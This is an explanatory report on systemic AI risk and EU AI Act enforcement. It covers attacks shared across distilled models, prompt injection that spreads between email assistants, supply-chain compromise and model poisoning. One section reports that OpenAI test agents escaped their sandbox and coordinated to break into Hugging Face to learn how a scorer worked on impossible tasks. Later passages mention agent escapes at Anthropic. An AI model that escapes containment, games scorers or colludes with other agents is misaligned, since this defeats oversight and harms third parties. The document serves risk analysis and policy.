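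Success rates for individual models don't show how many different attacks an adversary needs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that does:

systemic robustness = k ÷ M

M is the number of models in a group, and k is the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of them. If each of eight models needs its own attack, the value is 1. If one attack defeats all eight, it is 0.125.

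They used the measure to study distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Defeating all eight models in one group took an average of 5.4 attacks at first, 4.1 after the models had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of six, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

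Part of the decline could simply mean that each model became easier to attack. But in a test with ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% and systemic robustness by 15.0%, so the models probably also became vulnerable to more of the same attacks. The attackers in these experiments had full access to the models, which a criminal attacking a commercial chatbot would not have. Still, many developers train open models on the output of a few leading ones, so the finding concerns a common practice.

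### Agents that pass on instructions

A planted instruction can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose an email makes an assistant forward the same email to other people's assistants. The average number of new assistants that each affected one misleads is:

R = m × q

Here m is the number of assistants that receive the forwarded email and q is the share of them that obey it. Like an infectious disease, the attack grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

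If each assistant forwarded such an email to three others running the same model and half of them obeyed, in line with the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, R would be 1.5. One affected assistant could then lead to more than 3,000 new ones in the twentieth round. If only one in three recipients ran a vulnerable model, R could fall to 0.5 and the attack would fade after a few steps. Using different models therefore helps more against spread than against the initial attack, provided they are not vulnerable to the same text. The calculation assumes that every assistant may forward emails without asking and that nobody intervenes. Intervention is less likely when messages travel faster.

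### A compromised tool in March 2026

Organisations that use different models can still share a dangerous component. LiteLLM is a free software package that many companies use to connect their programs to language models from different providers. On 24 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public source of packages for the programming language Python. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions collected passwords, keys and files from the computers that installed them and sent these to the attackers.

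The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for less than an hour, but an analysis cited by Willison (2026) counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Many of these probably came from automated systems, so the number of affected companies is much smaller. The same analysis found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions, so a developer could install the malicious code through one of these packages without ever having heard of LiteLLM.

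According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, TeamPCP began the attack by compromising Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities. It then used the credentials it obtained to reach other trusted projects. Companies were exposed because they used Trivy as a security precaution.

Public accounts have exaggerated the role of AI in this incident. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that LiteLLM affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. But The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes the 434,000 as captured files and the number of organisations as a measure of potential exposure, not a count of victims. The security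 company SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, so at most about 125 could have entered the data through LiteLLM.

The incident illustrates shared dependence, but no model malfunctioned, so it is a poor example of an AI failure. It also fits none of Hacker and colleagues' four levels well. A provider could test its model thoroughly and still leave its customers exposed through the ordinary software around it.

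### Poisoned code, weak review and one exploit

The four threats can also combine, each making the next one easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker from the earlier example plants insecure code in a coding model's training data, and the model then writes the same flaw into the software of 500 companies. If each company has an independent reviewer who catches 90% of such flaws, 50 companies remain exposed. If they all use a reviewer model trained on the same poisoned data, and it catches only 10%, 450 remain exposed.

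*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about using closely related models to write, defend and test the same software. It cites an old experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes. Related models are likely to have even more in common than those programmers. Kim and colleagues also found shared errors when one model graded another's answers. The grader marked those errors as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

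The attacker now needs an exploit. If developing one costs $2,000 and it works on every copy of the flaw, the cost is $40 per company with independent review and about $4 without it. The poisoning has lowered the exploit's cost per company, and the exploit has let the attacker use a hidden weakness in a model to break into hundreds of companies. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests wouldn't prevent this, because the companies' requests are legitimate.

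Exploits can also help disinformation. An attacker who breaks into a newspaper's website or a ministry's social media account gains the owner's credibility and an audience that many propaganda campaigns lack. A false evacuation order sent from an emergency service's hacked account could do more harm than a large network of fake accounts, even if a person could have written the order without AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

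In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The models ran as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI, they got out through a vulnerability in an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models.

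Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from another organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

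These numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from any redactions marked in the text.

On a small scale, the incident resembles the example of the 1,000 organisations. The agents came from only two models and had access to the same service, so once one agent set up a way to communicate, the others could find it and use one another's discoveries. Testing the 1,200 agents one at a time would not have shown what they could do together.

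Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached some internal data and credentials, but reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Such tampering could have affected everyone who downloaded them. The incident is therefore better evidence of how systemic harm could happen than an example of it.

Hugging Face's defences also shared a weakness. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

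### Incidents that fit several categories

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw two familiar risks in the break-in: loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks. The EU's Code of Practice lists both as specified systemic risks. The agents carried out a sophisticated attack without being told to. The loss of control was only partial, because OpenAI could still contain the agents once it understood what they were doing. But it did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

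The right category also depended on what people knew at the time. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it could describe only an attack by an unknown AI system, which a database would probably have recorded as misuse by a person. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July changed the apparent cause from a human to an AI. The agents got in by using a malicious dataset to attack the software that processed it. This could be mistaken for data poisoning, but the dataset did not change what any model learned.

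Separate categories are still useful, because testing whether a model can write an exploit requires different skills from testing whether it stays within its instructions. A database can record a case that spans several categories as one incident, with a label for each step. Listing the components that the victims shared would also help, since most categories of harm leave them out.

Risk assessments are harder to fix. The Code recognises that one risk can trigger others, but providers set risk tiers for each specified risk separately. Suppose tests show that a model could escape its test environment, but that only one agent in 10,000 would try. That low rate is not enough to make the ability to escape acceptable, because in a run of 20,000 agents the chance that at least one tries is about 86%. If that agent leaves instructions where the others can find them, the rate measured in isolated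 agents no longer applies.

Assessing every combination of risks separately is impractical when the list is long. The Code's four specified risks form only six pairs, but the MIT repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs, not counting combinations of three. Assessors could instead start from components that many systems share, such as a popular model, a software package or a set of credentials, and ask which risks a failure there would trigger together.

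## How a taxonomy guides mitigation

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to follow a procedure for every systemic risk they identify, because listing a risk does not by itself reduce it. A signatory may release a model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. Cyber offence is a good example of how the procedure works, because it is one of the Code's four specified risks and testers can measure much of it.

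### Cyber offence, from listing to release

Suppose a provider is developing a coding model that may be good at writing exploits. The safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires the provider to have a written framework that sets out its risk tiers, the mitigations it would need at each tier, and a forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release.

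Cyber offence is on the compulsory list, so the provider can skip identifying the risk and start writing risk scenarios. The Code lets the provider decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. In one scenario, a criminal group might use the model to turn a newly published fix for hospital software into an exploit, then lock the records of 200 hospitals that have not installed the fix.

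The provider next gathers evidence from records of past attacks, interviews with experts, the abilities of rival models, and tests of its own model. For the hospital scenario, testers could give the model known flaws and count the working exploits it produces, then have it attack a simulated hospital network. The tests must bring out the model's full ability, so testers would give it good tools and switch off its refusals. Some of the testing must also be open-ended, because this may reveal abilities that nobody thought to look for.

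The provider uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It could build a quantitative model like SaferAI's, but the Code also accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", or a position in a matrix, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". As a result, two providers' estimates of the same risk may not be comparable.

The provider then compares the model with its risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. Suppose a provider's highest tier is the ability to take over a well-defended network in at least 10% of attempts, and the model fails in all 20 test runs. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so this is only weak evidence that the model is below the tier. The provider would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance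 below 5%.

Such uncertainty is one reason the Code requires a safety margin. The margin must also allow for improvements in the model after testing and for attackers who get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

An example with invented numbers shows how the margin can change a decision. The provider will accept up to a 2% yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes more than €1 billion in damage. Without the new model the chance is 1%, and the unprotected model would raise it to 4%.

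| Round | Added risk that remains | Total yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3 percentage points | 4% |
| Refusals and filters that stop 80% of misuse | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| The same safeguards, assuming skilled attackers cut their effect to 50% | 1.5 points | 2.5% |
| Exploit-writing only for vetted security firms, which removes three-quarters of what remains | about 0.4 points | about 1.4% |

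The safeguards seem sufficient in the second row, but not once a margin is added for skilled attackers, so the provider has to restrict access and assess the risk again. If it could not get the risk below 2%, it would have to hold the model back or, if the model were already in use, limit access, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The provider chose the 2% limit itself. The Code requires it to justify the limit but does not set a maximum acceptable risk.

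By the time of release, the provider must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It also contains at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. The provider does not need the office's approval, and it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main reasoning on time and the office considers it to be acting in good faith.

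After release, the provider must monitor the model's use and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if, for example, a model gains new tools. It must also report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved: two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity behind the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July 2026, so under the five-day rule an initial report would have been due by 24 July.

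### What the specified status adds

The same provider has more freedom with a risk outside the specified four, such as a model leaking private addresses from its training data. Even if the provider decides this risk is systemic, it could replace unsuitable tiers with another criterion, such as a maximum number of leaked addresses per million answers.

The provider must set tiers for the four specified risks, even where tiers fit poorly, as with harmful manipulation. A tester can measure how far a chatbot moves opinions in a ten-minute conversation, but this doesn't measure reach, and many real campaigns have failed because hardly anyone saw their content.

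Where tiers are compulsory, the provider must also estimate in its framework when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. This gives regulators some warning of the next jump in cyber capability, but not of changes in discrimination or privacy risks if the provider has used criteria other than tiers for those.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks

Providers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 companies that have followed. The analysis describes these voluntary policies as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

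The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and the safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders.

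OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, follows the Code closely. It covers risk identification, analysis and acceptance in the same order and sets risk tiers for the Code's four specified risks.

OpenAI has already had to apply its thresholds under uncertainty. Its GPT-5 model scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company then began planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to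 strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

Treating "cannot rule out" as grounds for action is a sensible safety margin. But the episode also exposed a weakness in the framework, because OpenAI is changing its rules just as its models approach the highest threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the document after the Astra finding and the break-in.

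Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds. Its 2023 policy defined capability levels and the mitigations each would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It also has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The policy still includes thresholds, since the May update revised one, according to Anthropic's list of versions.

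| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | High and Critical thresholds, each tied to required safeguards | Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| Who examines the case | An internal group that advises the leadership | Outside reviewers, under rules in the policy |
| Recent changes | Rewrite under way since August 2026 | Five versions between February and July 2026 |

With a threshold, outsiders can simply check whether the company released a model that had crossed it. A Risk Report can cover more of what determines harm, but it is harder to tell when a company has broken its word. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It expects the effect of Anthropic's change to depend on how the company carries it out and how competitors react. GovAI's view is fair, but the change also shows how little a voluntary commitment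 binds a company that can rewrite it. Signatories to the Code may also update their frameworks, but they have to explain each change in a log, send the AI Office the new version within five business days, and keep measurable tiers for the four specified risks.

### Who can stop which threat

A provider controls only some of the points at which someone could stop each threat.

| Threat | Where someone can stop it | Who can act | Main measures |
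|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | When the model reads an input, and before it acts | Provider; maker of the product | Adversarial training, filters, fewer tools, confirmation of risky actions |
| Data poisoning | Before and during training; afterwards, mainly when the model acts | Maintainers of datasets; provider | Records of where data came from, filtering, tests for triggers, checks on agents' actions |
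| Exploit generation | When someone asks for the exploit, and at the targeted computer | Provider; software developers; owners of computers | Refusals, vetted access, monitoring of use, early search for flaws, fast patching |
| Disinformation | When someone produces the content, and when it spreads | Provider; platforms | Monitoring of use, provenance marks, detection of coordinated accounts |

The Code imposes duties only on providers, so it covers only part of this table. It cannot require hospitals to install fixes or platforms to remove fake accounts. To narrow this gap, it lists "offering tools for other actors" as a possible mitigation. For example, a provider could give software developers a program that scans their code for flaws. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview to defenders combined this idea with another on the Code's list, giving access in stages.

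The best place to intervene depends on what attackers can do instead. If, for example, 40% of the criminals who want AI to write an exploit can manage with an open-weight model, even perfect refusals by every commercial provider would stop at most 60% of these attacks. If the owners of all affected computers patched the flaw in time, they would stop every attack that relies on it, including those that involve no AI. But thousands of owners would have to act, while a handful of providers can change their models this month. It makes sense to use refusals to gain time while owners install the patch.

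Work against data poisoning needs to start before training, because checking the source of a dataset is much cheaper than retraining a model after someone finds a backdoor. The Code's procedure includes lighter tests during development, but it concentrates on the period around release, which is late for this threat.

### What experts would choose

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked specialists which measures would work. They drew up a list of measures from the literature, tested a 37-item version on 15 people at a conference, and cut it to 27. These ranged from technical methods, such as adversarial training, to company rules, such as protection for whistleblowers. They then invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to take the survey, and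 76 completed it.

The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with other serious threats to public health and safety; and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures stood out on both questions. The table gives the share of experts who agreed, for the risks with the lowest and highest agreement.

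| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of safety incidents and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
| Outside audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Governance structures such as risk committees and internal auditors | 59% | 79% |
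| Limits set by a third party that halt development or deployment | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits in their combination of ten measures, more than chose any other measure. They valued audits because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to overlook problems. Some doubted that audits would catch slow or complex harms, and noted that auditors lack standard methods. In explaining their support for incident reporting, many compared it to the system in aviation, where crews also report near misses.

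Adversarial training and careful selection of training data, which bear most directly on attacks against models, were not among the top eight measures. This doesn't mean that they fail, because the questions were about harm to society, and a technical defence that works well against one route of attack may do little to protect elections or reduce discrimination. Several experts also preferred a mix of measures to relying on particular technical fixes.

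Small differences in the table mean little. With 76 respondents, a figure of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even in a random sample. This sample was not random. Uuk and colleagues found many of the experts through their own networks, and people who worry about AI were probably more willing to finish a long questionnaire. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the survey is weak evidence of how hard the measures are to carry out.

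The wording of the questions matters more. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, so their answers describe the measures at their best. The share of experts who agree also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If 91% of experts believe that incident reporting would reduce a risk, they may still expect a reduction of only a few per cent. The survey also didn't cover what the measures cost.

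Opinion of this kind can show where specialists from different fields agree, and their reasons can reveal problems that a regulator has missed. But a provider with a fixed budget cannot use it to decide whether to spend the next million euros on filters or on auditors. To inform that decision, researchers need data on incidents before and after companies adopt a measure, which Uuk and colleagues also call for. The Code includes some form of the survey's three favourite measures: incident reporting, risk assessment before release and outside evaluation. This only weakly confirms the survey's results, because both works draw on the same community and one of the survey's authors later became involved in the Code, though the survey was separate.

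Catalogues help with the earlier task of finding out which measures exist. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes sources of risk alongside established and experimental ways to manage them, from training to deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's 2025 mapping of mitigations sorts measures from existing frameworks into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. A provider can use such lists to check whether it has overlooked a kind of measure. The lists have the same limitation as catalogues of risks, since a measure may appear often because it is easy to recommend.

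### Enforcement since August 2026

The survey assumes a competent regulator. That assumption became testable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, require mitigations, and have a provider restrict or withdraw a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

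According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office had already spent a year in technical discussions with providers and sees its formal powers as a tool for when discussion is not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how it has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

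The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

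The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. This was useful because the Code requires such evaluation for most models in its class, and the experts in the survey had complained about the lack of standard methods.

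The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It was concerned about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

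Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A case would probably depend on whether the rules cover a model that escapes during internal testing. The Act has exemptions for research, while the Code calls for providers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the exemptions applied to these incidents, the Act would not cover a kind of accident that has already happened more than once.

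The AI Office has a small staff for this work. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

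The unit's forty people have to examine several models from each of about ten companies, across at least four risks, and the companies release new versions every few months. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the unit. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The chairs also pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which enforces no regulation, recruits faster and pays technical staff far more than governments usually do.

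### Do listed risks crowd out the others?

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT, one of those who opposed removing discrimination from the compulsory list, now sees a similar danger in enforcement. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, she warns the Commission against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because these make headlines. Her concern is reasonable with so small a staff, since officials investigating an escaped agent have less time for biased hiring advice.

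The Commission can reply that a provider's duties extend beyond the listed risks. A signatory must describe in its report how it looked for risks of all five types, including risks to fundamental rights, so the AI Office can ask why discrimination is missing. The Commission's August questions about outside evaluators and monitoring also apply to more than cyberattacks. In its announcement that month, the Commission mentioned threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks.

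This reply works only if somebody checks the reports for omissions. Outsiders can't easily do so, because a signatory publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The Commission could reduce the problem with little effort by asking every provider for its list of rejected risks and publishing the common reasons for rejection.

### Capability tiers as measures of risk

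Equally capable models fall into the same cyber tier even if one is open-weight and therefore probably much more dangerous. A low-tier model isn't necessarily safe either, since the criminals behind the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly didn't need a high-tier one.

The wording of a tier can also delay action. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capabilities is vague and depends on automation, although a model could help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. It also argues that how much assurance the safeguards must give is unclear.

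Defenders of tiers can answer that a provider can measure capability before release but can see harm only afterwards. Under the Code, the tier is also only part of the assessment. The Code calls for a separate estimate of probability and severity, and it allows tiers to take account of a model's tendencies and of risk estimates. It also directs providers to consider their release plans when they choose safeguards.

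Tiers are therefore reasonable triggers for closer examination and stronger safeguards. But a model's falling below a tier is weak evidence that it is safe, because it can still add to harm if millions of people use it or if attackers need only modest help. People would be less likely to assume such a model is safe if its provider reported its expected harm alongside its tier, with the assumptions behind both.

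### Checking what providers report

A provider could also satisfy the Code on paper without making its models safer. The provider writes the framework, the model report, the updates and the incident reports, and it also chooses the scenarios and sets the limits. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

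Virkkunen's account of the summer's incidents supports them. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, in which case even an honest report will be incomplete.

Written records still have some value. If a provider has to write down the conditions under which its reasoning fails, the AI Office can later hold the provider to what it wrote. The random samples make it harder to present only flattering results, and outside evaluators may publish their findings, normally after a delay of no more than 30 business days. The Code also reduces some paperwork by relaxing certain duties for models that are as safe as one already assessed.

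The Commission can also test a model itself. The AI Office would only need to rerun a few of a provider's cyber tests, chosen at random. A large difference in the results would show that the provider's report was unreliable, and the prospect of such checks would give every provider a reason to report carefully. But the tests need skilled people, and Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate as they advance.
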